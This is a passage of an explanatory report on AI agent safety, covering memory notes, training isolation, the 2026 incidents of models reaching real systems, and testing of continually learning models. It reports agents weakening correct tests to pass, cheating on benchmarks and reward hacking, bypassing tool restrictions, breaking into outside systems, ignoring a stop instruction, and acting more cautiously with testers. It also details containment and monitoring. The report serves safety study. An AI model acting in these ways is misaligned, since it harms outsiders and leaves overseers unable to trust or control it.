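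The paper describes the mistake in terms of scope. Let H be the original session, m the note and sc( ) the set of situations in which a permission applies. A note is too broad if sc(m) includes situations that are not in sc(H). For example, "go ahead, no need to check with me" applies to one clean-up, but the agent may write "do not ask for confirmation". Suppose an agent follows its notes exactly and skipping the check is harmful everywhere except in clean-ups. With a note that mentions clean-ups, it does no harm. If the note leaves them out, its rate of harmful actions is

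P(x ≠ c)

where x is the situation of a new task and c is the clean-up. If 30% of its later tasks are something else, the agent acts harmfully in 30% of them all.

An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But these ratings did not consistently predict which notes led to unsafe actions, so a developer can't rely on reading the notes to find the dangerous ones. An agent can also apply a correctly worded record too widely. When the two models received the full transcript of the chore instead of their own notes, they still skipped checks in 10 to 60% of cases.

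Liang and colleagues found similar problems with other harmless requests:

- Some users asked for kindness after a painful event. With the resulting notes, all five Claude models in the study more often preferred the user's poem when it was the weaker of two, by 26 to 35 percentage points.
- Other users complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them. With notes from these sessions, Opus 4.7 found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.
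- In another experiment, agents correctly updated software tests that had become out of date. They later changed tests that were right, so that the tests no longer detected a broken safeguard. Sonnet 5 did this in 82% of runs with notes and 3% without.

Greater capability did not reliably protect the models. On a benchmark whose tests can be passed only by cheating, notes from the test repairs raised the cheating rate from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8, but by 4 percentage points for the older Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

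Filters against poisoned memories would not prevent any of this, because nobody in these sessions did anything malicious. However, the researchers designed the tasks to expose the problem and tested mostly Claude models. Software also put the notes into every new session whether or not they were relevant, so a product that retrieved only relevant notes might do better.

### Safer after a few ordinary tasks

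Sun and colleagues found that experience can also make agents safer. They built a benchmark with 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account or an email program. Before each harmful request, the agent completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks in the same session. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the seven models avoided doing harm.

| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
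|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

All seven models were safer after 20 tasks, by 9 to 52 percentage points, and those that were least safe at the start improved most. The models also became safer on two existing benchmarks, and their skill at using tools hardly changed. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt helped at every stage, but the models were still less safe at the start of a session than later.

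To find the cause, Sun and colleagues changed parts of the conversation. When they kept the users' requests but replaced the agent's replies with random text, Llama-3.3-70B still improved from 24 to 80%. When they kept the replies and replaced the requests, it improved only from 24 to 26%. The pattern was weaker in some other models, but on average the requests mattered more. They suggest that a series of tool tasks activates the more careful behaviour the model learned for agent work. Their hypothesis doesn't explain why the system prompt, which already describes the model as an agent, has so little effect.

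Some models stopped using their tools properly after random replies, so random replies are not a useful safety measure. Real tasks avoided this problem, and the researchers therefore recommend that developers have an agent complete 5 to 10 real tasks before users can use it. They tested only open models, most of them small.

### How both results can be true

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they measured different things. Sun and colleagues counted how often agents avoided carrying out harmful requests, while Liang and colleagues counted how often agents failed to check legitimate ones. An agent could get better at refusing to commit fraud as it works and still send money to an unverified account because it follows an old note's instruction not to ask.

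This doesn't explain the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, who also used harmful requests. Both teams used Agent-SafetyBench. Sun's models became an average of 8 points safer on it after 20 tasks, while stored experience made Zhao's models 2 to 7 points less safe on its web tasks. The studies differed in their models and how they judged answers, but also in what their agents carried forward.

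| | What the agent carries forward | How long it lasts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The whole conversation, with up to 20 ordinary tasks | One session | Safer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Short procedures taken from completed tasks | Until someone removes them | Carries out more harmful requests |
| Liang and colleagues | The agent's own notes, or a transcript | Into new sessions | Skips checks and hides faults |

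In Sun's experiment, the agent saw the requests behind its earlier work, and these seem to be what helped. A condensed procedure keeps the steps but drops most of that context. Some of Liang's results support this explanation. In the experiment with broken safeguards, Sonnet 5 weakened a correct test in 82% of runs when it had its own notes from earlier sessions. When it had the full transcript of those sessions, it did so in only 1% of runs, slightly less than with no memory at all.

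However, transcripts increased unsafe actions when they included a user's permission to skip confirmation. Sun's ordinary tasks contained no such permission. None of the three teams compared all these conditions with the same models and tasks, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The benefit of a warm-up disappears when the session ends, but a bad note that an agent writes during the warm-up can affect every later session. Such notes could eventually do more harm than the warm-up prevents.

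### Testing changes to an agent's instructions

Developers can test a change to an agent's notes or instructions before it takes effect, as they would test a new checkpoint. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report by the research team behind the health assistant Kicker, describes such a procedure. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here means only changes to the assistant's written instructions, while its weights stay fixed. The procedure works as follows:

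1. Software runs the current and proposed instructions on the same test cases, such as an email that asks the assistant to forward private health information.
2. It repeats the cases that fail, to rule out chance.
3. It temporarily undoes parts of the change to find which part caused the failure.
4. It adds a rule or has a language model rewrite the faulty part, at most twice per attempt.
5. It adopts the result only if the assistant is no riskier than before and remains about as useful. Otherwise the old instructions stay in place.

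The team tested this with two deliberately risky changes, one of which told the assistant to share requested details and stop asking questions. Across three models, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempted updates, 12 because of risk and 8 because they made the assistant less useful. With Qwen3-14B, adopting either change without the procedure would have raised violations in 140 simulated attacks from 21 to 39 or 55, depending on the change.

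Repairing an update was harder than rejecting it. None of the 20 repairs that added a standard rule passed the checks. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model rewrote the instructions, and violations fell from 9 in 84 attacks to none. A general rule the researchers wrote by hand did equally well. Even if the 84 attacks had been independent, the true violation rate could be as high as 3.5% at 95% confidence, and the uncertainty is greater because they were repeats of only 28 cases. The researchers were also testing their own product, using invented accounts and types of attack they already knew.

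The report also shows that deleted information can return to memory, though deletion should be one of memory's main advantages over training. The researchers deleted an itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 minutes without use, an entry with the same information had appeared. The original messages were still stored, so the software could extract the information again. The assistant has a more thorough deletion function, which the researchers did not test. A user who deletes a harmful note may also have to delete the conversation it came from.

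## Should AI agents be trained with access to live systems?

Researchers tested Kicker's health assistant with invented accounts, so its mistakes leaked no real person's private information. An agent that practises on real websites and software can make similar mistakes with other people's data. In 2026 OpenAI decided to keep its most advanced models off the live internet during training. This protects outsiders, but a model may learn less from a copy of the internet than from the real one.

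### Why developers want real practice

Agents learn to use computers largely by trial and error. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that operates a browser and other tools. The team gave the model a task and the tools, let it work out which to use, and rewarded it according to the result. This method didn't require thousands of recorded demonstrations of mouse clicks, so OpenAI could train the agent on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) at once.

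This method needs a wide variety of tasks and a reliable way to grade them, and the live internet offers both. Suppose an agent is learning to book train tickets. On a real site, a cookie notice may cover the button the agent needs, or the last seat may sell while the agent fills in the form. A valid ticket at the end proves that the booking worked.

A saved copy of the railway's site contains the pages but not the server program that finds trains and sells seats. Engineers have to write a substitute, which may accept a booking that the real program would reject. They then have to write another substitute for every other site. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) said that training draws on many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments.

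A faulty copy of a live system can also teach an agent to cheat. If a saved website lacks the page with the answer, the agent can earn its reward only by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments like this, and those that make cheating easy, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for faults such as broken tasks.

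Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In tests, this model attacked simulated outside companies, while the version before that training did not misbehave as much. A model can therefore learn dangerous habits in training without access to real systems, and keep them after release.

### How a training error reaches outsiders

On a live site, a wrong action can send a message, spend money or change someone's records. In one run that Anthropic reviewed, Claude submitted a police tip form containing invented information, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The recipients flagged the submission as spam and did not forward it.

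Developers can undo what a model has learned more easily than what it has done to others. In February 2026, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview and went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier. That removed the behavior from the weights, but restoring a checkpoint cannot recall a message a model has sent or repair someone else's server that it has damaged.

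Training can also reinforce harmful behavior. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server and finds the answer to its task there, and the grader marks the answer correct. The company suffers the same harm whether this happens in training or in an evaluation of a frozen model, but in training the reward also makes the agent more likely to break in again. The evaluation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't have this effect.

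Rare errors matter when an agent makes many attempts. The 3/p rule for self-driving cars also applies here. If an agent completes 10,000 closely supervised runs without harming anyone, its developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful runs is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million live training runs would include about 300 harmful ones. As with miles driven by older software, the supervised runs are weaker evidence once training has changed the model.

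### Incidents in 2026

The best-known incidents of the year happened in evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI at first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

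OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reported that none of those organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same partner, which had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did.

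Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL training, and found nothing else as severe. This is some evidence that its training had not caused comparable harm. But the search may have missed incidents, because software discarded most of the transcripts in a first pass and Claude reviewed the rest, and Anthropic's earlier search had missed one.

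Some incidents were caused by a mistaken connection, but the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. It reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model briefly gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* does not identify anyone outside OpenAI whom the model harmed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

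OpenAI had already removed these models' live access by then, as its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) makes clear. The event therefore shows that isolation can fail, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer gives a model live access on purpose.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considers much less severe. They affected a university's server and websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified the agencies and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations.

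### OpenAI's three stages

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company argues that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. A model gets wider access in three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

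1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Because it cannot yet rely on the model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring.
2. In internal use, OpenAI's employees give the model practical work. They can let it use more of the internet, the company's chat system, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
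3. In external use, customers get access. From the second stage on, OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

For the first stage, OpenAI has built an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages, where agents can browse, search and use applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". The restriction on internet access will stay until better safeguards justify wider access, but OpenAI has not said which improvements would be enough.

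OpenAI tests the barrier by having its strongest models try to get past it. OpenAI reports that the models found several weaknesses, which it used to strengthen its defences, but no route to the internet that they could easily have used without the monitors detecting it. Such tests will miss any weakness that only a more capable model could find.

The second stage is called "internal" because of who uses the model, but an agent with wide internet access can affect anyone, so the stage protects outsiders less than the name suggests. The safety review before that stage has to use a model's behaviour in copies of real systems to judge how it will treat the real ones.

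### Practice at other companies

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the July incidents. It told Axios that it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of the training was running again, but some environments were waiting for a manual review and others for a newer version of the monitor. In October, Anthropic was still fixing or removing environments that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools. The Tribune's report from that month does not mention whether all the paused environments had restarted.

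Anthropic has not clearly adopted OpenAI's rule for training. InfoCom says Anthropic limits its newest models' access to the open internet, but The Tribune's more detailed account covers only internal evaluations. Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which still allows exceptions.

Engadget lists Google among the companies whose AI has reportedly misbehaved recently, but does not cover how Google trains its agents. Cursor trains Composer partly on work in customers' real projects. These customers have at least asked for the work and can see some of the results, unlike the owner of a website that an agent visits for practice.

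### What isolation costs

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research from the stronger security. Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Before OpenAI announced its policy, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect move research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom reports that he also doubted whether the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI has since gone ahead with its policy, although rivals that keep live access may be able to train faster.

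These are demands on time and money, and they don't show how much skill a model loses. Engadget and ETV Bharat both report OpenAI's claim that training does not need the live internet, but neither report includes a measurement to support it. Adler and the security engineer gave opinions about the practical difficulties, not experimental results.

A developer could measure the loss from offline training by training two copies of a model on equal numbers of tasks, one offline and one with closely supervised live access, and comparing them on websites that neither had seen. The gap would probably be small for finding a fact in a reference work and larger for using services that change every week. The pneumonia detectors that lost accuracy at new hospitals make some loss plausible, but an X-ray model is a poor guide to its size for a web agent.

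Isolation may also make a model less safe, if a model that has practised only in copies treats a real system as another copy. Anthropic's preliminary investigation suggests that something similar happened in its July cases. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet to fit that belief. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". Developers who train offline could word their prompts as carefully, and penalise a harmful action in the copy as heavily as if it were real. The incidents do not show that offline training caused the confusion, since the false statements in the prompts could explain it.

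### Between a sealed copy and the open internet

Developers can also choose something between full isolation and full access:

| Access | What an agent can practise | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded websites | Searching and reading | Pages go out of date, and missing ones can make a task impossible |
| Read-only access to live sites | Finding current information on unfamiliar pages | The agent may overload a site or get around the limit |
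| Test accounts on real services | Placing orders and sending messages that reach no customer | The agent may leave the account and reach real ones |
| Systems of partners who have agreed | Whole jobs with real software | The agent may affect people who have not agreed |

Read-only access is safe only if the model cannot get around the limit. Anthropic found that some models had bypassed restrictions in their web tools, in some cases to obtain information that a site charges for. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step. With a test account, the form would not have reached anyone.

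Partners need strict rules, because a mistake in a partner's set-up led to Anthropic's July incidents. The company now asks outside testers of its less restricted models to work without internet access by default, check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each task is solvable. The prompt must state what the model may interact with, and a live monitor must be able to end the run. Anthropic wrote these rules for evaluations, but they would suit training with partners just as well.

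For the most capable models, training in a sealed copy is a better default than training on live systems. Outsiders would bear much of the harm from a mistake on a live system, while the developer can later recover some of the skill lost by training offline. If an agent at the internal stage fails on a new kind of booking page, engineers can add a similar page to the copy and train the next version on it. This is slower than live practice and misses whatever the engineers fail to reproduce, but the agent does not have to repeat its mistakes on strangers' websites. Test accounts and read-only access are easier to justify for agents with little ability to break into other systems, as long as someone has checked that the limits hold.

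## How can a system be tested if it keeps changing?

Training an agent in a sealed copy of the internet lets its developer test it before it can affect outsiders. But if the agent keeps learning after release, the test results apply to a checkpoint that may no longer be in use.

### Why test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains the problem with an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives little help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. It then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Over six months, its behaviour could change in several ways without anyone attacking it:

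- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it becomes more knowledgeable about exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal mostly have a legitimate purpose, so the model learns to give in when someone objects.
- The model learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and it becomes more cautious with testers than with users.

Suppose 95% of the people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. If the reward signal is user satisfaction, the model earns a good score whenever it gives in, including to the other 5%. Once it always gives in, at 100,000 objections a month, it would help about 5,000 people it should have refused.

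Testing the live model more often may not solve this, because the model could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. A developer can avoid that by testing a copy and discarding what it learns. However, *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that companies also learn what evaluators look for, so even a frozen model may behave differently in tests and in use.

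Outside testers have less time than the developer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) lists short testing windows among the testers' difficulties and notes that companies give them access voluntarily. If a government institute spent three weeks testing a model that changed every day, its report would be out of date by the time it was published.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that tests at release don't measure how a learning system's behaviour develops. A developer could study this by giving many copies of a model several months' worth of simulated work and testing each copy at intervals. If 5 of 100 copies became unsafe, the developer would know that the learning procedure was risky even though the released checkpoint had passed its tests. The result would depend on how closely the simulated work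 resembled real use.

### What the developer no longer controls

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, attributes part of the risk to developers losing control over training data. In the laboratory, a developer can remove exercises that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, the model trains on whatever work customers give it and earns reward for succeeding at it.

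The analysis compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. An agent that improves at this gets better at helping students deceive their teachers.

An agent's own reasoning could also change its goals. If its developer has told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, it may find that these goals conflict and decide that one matters most. A chatbot without memory loses that conclusion when the chat ends, but an agent that learns can keep it, and other copies that share its memory or weight updates may adopt it too. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and several researchers disagree about how such reflection would affect an agent's goals.

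Learning after release can also weaken safeguards that developers added earlier. Some developers filter dangerous information out of a model's original training data, but users could later supply it. A malicious user could do so one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset that a customer submits for fine-tuning.

An agent's memory also makes testing harder. Automated tools can put a frozen model through thousands of scenarios, but an agent that has worked for months may act on what it remembers. Testers can invent a large memory for the agent, but according to the analysis, it would be much harder to imitate a real one, in which each event led to the next over months.

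### Limited, readable and delayed updates

These risks depend on how the system learns. According to the same analysis, they are much more severe when updates are unlimited and unreadable. Text notes are easier to correct than weights, and software can filter what an agent has kept as well as what it has seen.

Readable updates can still be hard to judge, as Liang and colleagues found with their agents' notes. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned in a few files.

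A developer can instead let a model learn inside the company and release snapshots only as fast as staff can test them. Customers then get tested snapshots but have to wait for improvements. According to the LessWrong analysis, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public models with unlimited, unreadable updates, but competition could change this if freely available models of that kind became much more capable.

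Continual learning might also let developers correct faults sooner. If an assistant started turning off certificate checks, its developer could retrain it the same day, which might work more reliably than adding an instruction to the system prompt. But a method that teaches skills well may not teach safe behaviour equally well, and each repair creates another checkpoint to test.

*angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series, says it is hard to predict which safeguards will matter because continual learning "largely doesn't exist yet" in language models. Live updating is still largely absent, but Cursor's five-hour retraining loop already leaves little time for testing.

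### The cost of testing every checkpoint

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that its assistant turns off certificate checks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the 3/p rule used for self-driving cars, it needs

3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure

If a developer ships a new checkpoint every five hours, or 4.8 a day, and each one needs 30,000 clean trials, the developer needs 144,000 clean trials a day.

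| New checkpoint | Clean trials needed per day |
|---|---|
| Every six months | about 160 |
| Every week | about 4,300 |
| Every day | 30,000 |
| Every five hours | 144,000 |
| After every interaction | 30,000 for each interaction |

If each trial took one minute, 100 machines running day and night could handle the trials for a five-hour loop, and a large company could afford that. Judging the results is harder. If a person spent a minute on each trial, the company would need 300 people working eight hours a day, so it would have to rely mostly on automatic graders and accept their mistakes.

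Some good checkpoints would also fail the test by chance. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks is ten times safer than the developer requires, but it has only about a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. The developer could run more trials after a failure instead of rejecting the model, but one failure raises the total number of trials needed to about 47,000.

These figures cover one kind of failure and assume that the trials resemble real tasks. Some evaluations are also too slow to repeat every five hours. For example, experts test whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon by probing it with increasingly sophisticated requests.

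### When earlier results still count

Earlier test results remain valid if nothing that affects the tested behaviour has changed. For example, if each customer has a private set of extra weights, updating one customer's set does not affect the results for the others, so the developer has to retest only the updated version.

When an update affects everyone, the developer can reduce grading by comparing the new checkpoint's answers with the old one's. Suppose the old checkpoint passed 30,000 trials and the new one gives identical answers in 29,400 of them. Staff have to grade only the other 600. If those pass too, the new checkpoint has also passed all 30,000 trials.

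This reduces the grading but not the computing, because the new checkpoint still has to answer every request. The developer also has to control the randomness in how language models choose words, or many answers will differ for unimportant reasons. And if the developer repeatedly uses the same trials to choose between checkpoints, it may choose one that does well on those trials and worse elsewhere.

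An update still needs testing even if it is small or its training data is harmless. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many more harmful requests, although nobody had tried to weaken its refusals. Unless the developer can show that an update does not change the tested behaviour, older results are only supporting evidence, as are miles driven with older versions of self-driving software.

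### Tests before users see the update

Developers usually begin with regression tests, which they rerun on each checkpoint to see whether anything has become worse. These tests miss faults that nobody has thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

They can also miss a slow decline if developers compare each checkpoint only with the one before. Suppose a developer releases a checkpoint every five hours and dismisses any fall of up to half a percentage point as chance. Over ten days, 48 such falls could lower the share of harmful requests the model refuses from 98% to 74%. Comparing each checkpoint with the last one that passed a full evaluation would reveal the decline.

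Running a new checkpoint in shadow mode, where users do not see its answers, shows how it handles live requests that the test writers did not imagine. For a coding assistant, software can compare the hidden suggestion with the line the programmer finally typed.

Users don't see the new system's answers in shadow mode, so the developer cannot learn whether they would reward flattery or believe a false claim. Shadow mode is also less informative for long tasks. Suppose the new agent would delete a file at the third step, but the old agent keeps it. Every later step in the record follows from the old agent's choice, so the developer can see that the agents disagreed but not what the new agent would have done next.

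### Estimating results from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. As Rawat explains, "off-policy" means that the policy under study did not produce the data. The simplest estimate is an average in which each reward has a weight:

estimated score = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, rᵢ is the reward in record i, xᵢ is the situation and aᵢ is the action taken. The new policy would have chosen that action with probability π, and the old one chose it with probability μ. A record counts for more if the new policy would take the action more often.

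Suppose a coding assistant receives vague requests and can either ask a question or edit the code immediately. Under the old policy, it asked in 10% of cases, and under the new one it would ask in 50%. The reward is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Records | Satisfied users | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 100 | 80 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 400 |
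| Edit the code | 900 | 540 | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 300 |

The new policy's estimated score is (400 + 300) / 1,000 = 0.70, compared with 620 / 1,000 = 0.62 for the old one. The developer gets this estimate without showing the new policy to any users.

But each record of a question counts five times, so small chance differences can change the estimate a lot. If 70 of those 100 users had been satisfied instead of 80, the estimate would fall to 0.65. The 95% range around 0.70 is roughly 0.62 to 0.78, so these records barely show that the new policy is better. The developer would need about eight times as many records to match the precision of a direct trial.

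The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because the weights for successive steps multiply. A record with a weight of 5 at each of five steps counts 5⁵ = 3,125 times, so a few unusual records can determine the whole estimate.

The method also can't account for actions that the old policy never took. If the new agent sometimes deletes databases and the old one never did, the estimate leaves out the damage because the records contain no deletions. Having the old policy explore at random would produce data on more actions, but real databases should not be deleted to collect it.

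Rawat also warns that standard methods assume no hidden factor influences both the action and its result, which is often untrue in practice. In the sepsis example, the records left out how healthy patients looked. A software company can largely avoid this problem if its model chose every action and the logs include the model's full input and the probability of each choice. Even then, the estimate is only as good as the reward, so a policy that flatters users can still score highly.

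### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A developer learns more from a staged release when each stage lasts longer. Suppose a service has a million sessions a day and runs a new checkpoint on 1% of them. In five hours, the checkpoint handles about 2,080 sessions. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has only about a 19% chance of appearing in that time.

The developer would have to wait three days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. By then, a five-hour loop would have produced 14 more checkpoints. A short stage is good at finding common failures, such as code that does not run, but it can miss rare ones and harm that takes months to appear. The choice of measure also matters, as GPT-4o's misleading A/B tests showed.

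After full release, monitoring software checks for changes in the model's behaviour. It can count how often the assistant turns off certificate checks, but only if someone has decided to count that. Adding more measures produces more false alarms. If the software tracks 100 independent measures and chance triggers each alarm 1% of the time, it will raise about one false alarm per checkpoint, or about five a day if a new checkpoint arrives every five hours. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, but a stricter threshold would miss small, real changes.

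When monitoring finds a fault, the developer can roll back by restoring an earlier checkpoint, but first has to find one without the fault. If a checkpoint is released every five hours and the fault appeared at some point during a 30-day period, there are 144 checkpoints to consider. As long as the fault persisted once it appeared, staff can test the middle checkpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about eight rounds. The developer also loses anything useful the model learned after the fault appeared, unless it can train the model on that again.

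Rollback restores the model, but it cannot remove insecure code that customers have already installed. The faulty version's notes may also remain in an agent's memory, and its records in the training data. If the developer retrains the restored checkpoint on those records with the same reward, the fault could return.

### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a released model to stay within a measurable distance of the version testers examined. If the model drifted further, the developer would have to evaluate it again.

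Choosing what to measure is difficult. The total change in the weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to behaviour, since a small change to weights involved in refusals may matter more than a large change elsewhere. A developer could instead measure how often the system refuses a fixed set of requests, and order new tests if that rate fell by two percentage points. This measures behaviour directly, but only on those requests.

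Looking inside the model might provide an earlier warning. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check after each batch of updates whether those features still worked. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools for this are not yet mature, because current methods for studying a model's internals depend on the model staying fixed.

Some researchers try to reduce drift during training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safe behaviour as a form of catastrophic forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning to prevent it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) selects training examples by their gradients, which measure how strongly each example would change the weights. It found that examples with high gradients damaged safety more,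 while those with moderate gradients taught the task with little damage. These methods can make drift less likely, but the developer still has to test how much each update has changed the model.

### Proving that an update is safe

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to avoid that repeated testing. They calculate a region around the model's current weights in which every possible version meets a chosen standard. The method works as follows:

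1. The developer chooses a standard, such as a minimum accuracy on a set of test examples.
2. Software gives each weight a range around its current value. Together, the ranges form a box of possible models.
3. For each test example, the software calculates limits on the model's outputs for every combination of weights in the box. It counts the example as correct only if the right answer wins in the worst case.
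4. An algorithm enlarges the box while trying to keep worst-case accuracy above the minimum, and a final calculation confirms the result.
5. If later training moves a weight outside its range, the software moves it back to the nearest edge.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose it gives an example the score 2w₁ + w₂, and its answer is correct if the score is positive. The current weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, so the score is 1.5. If each weight can move by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is

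2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3

The answer is therefore correct everywhere in the box. Suppose new training would set w₁ to 0.2 and w₂ to −0.6, giving a score of −0.2 and a wrong answer. Since w₁ has to stay between 0.6 and 1.4, the software raises it to 0.6. The score is then 0.6, and the answer remains correct.

The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so even a malicious user could not push the model below the standard. For a series of tasks, the software keeps the weights inside the region where all the boxes overlap. The guarantee is a much better reason to carry over earlier results than the fact that the weights changed only slightly.

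The guarantee applies directly only to the test examples. To extend it to new examples of the same kind, the developer has to add a margin for chance. With 10,000 independent examples that played no part in choosing the box, a standard formula gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is adequate for average accuracy but much too wide for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. The guarantee also does not cover changes in the kinds of requests users make.

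The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs and text classification. In the text experiments, they used frozen language models to convert each passage into numbers, and retrained only the single layer that used those numbers to classify the passage, for example as hate speech or not. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, though it sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new one. These experiments do not show that the method could preserve a chatbot's refusals when training changes all of its weights.

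The calculated limits become looser with each layer, so in larger networks the software may have to keep the early layers almost fixed, even if many changes to them would be harmless. Restricting the weights can also prevent useful learning. In one test with handwritten digits, the model reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used some data from that task in advance to choose which weights could move, accuracy rose to 73%. But in real deployment, a developer often does not know what the model will have to learn next.

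### Scheduled updates in Google's sleep framework

A system that updates its weights on a schedule could leave time for tests. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and Cornell University, describes such a system. The model takes in new information while "awake", then receives none while "asleep" and works on what it has already learned.

The system builds on Google's Nested Learning, with recent information in the fast-changing parts of the network and lasting knowledge in the slow ones. Before a fast part replaces its weights, sleep transfers what it has learned to a slower part:

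1. The software calculates new weights for the fast part but does not apply them.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower part. It trains only these, so that the model with all the planned changes reproduces the answers of the model before the changes.
3. It applies the new weights to the fast part and clears the small sets that earlier sleep periods had added there.

In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice examples, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each selected example. The software then rewards the model for examples that improved the copy's performance.

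A developer could test the new version between the second and third steps, when all the planned changes are ready but the old model is still intact. If the new version failed, the developer could discard it and keep the old one. Dreaming can change the model again, so the model would need another test before waking up.

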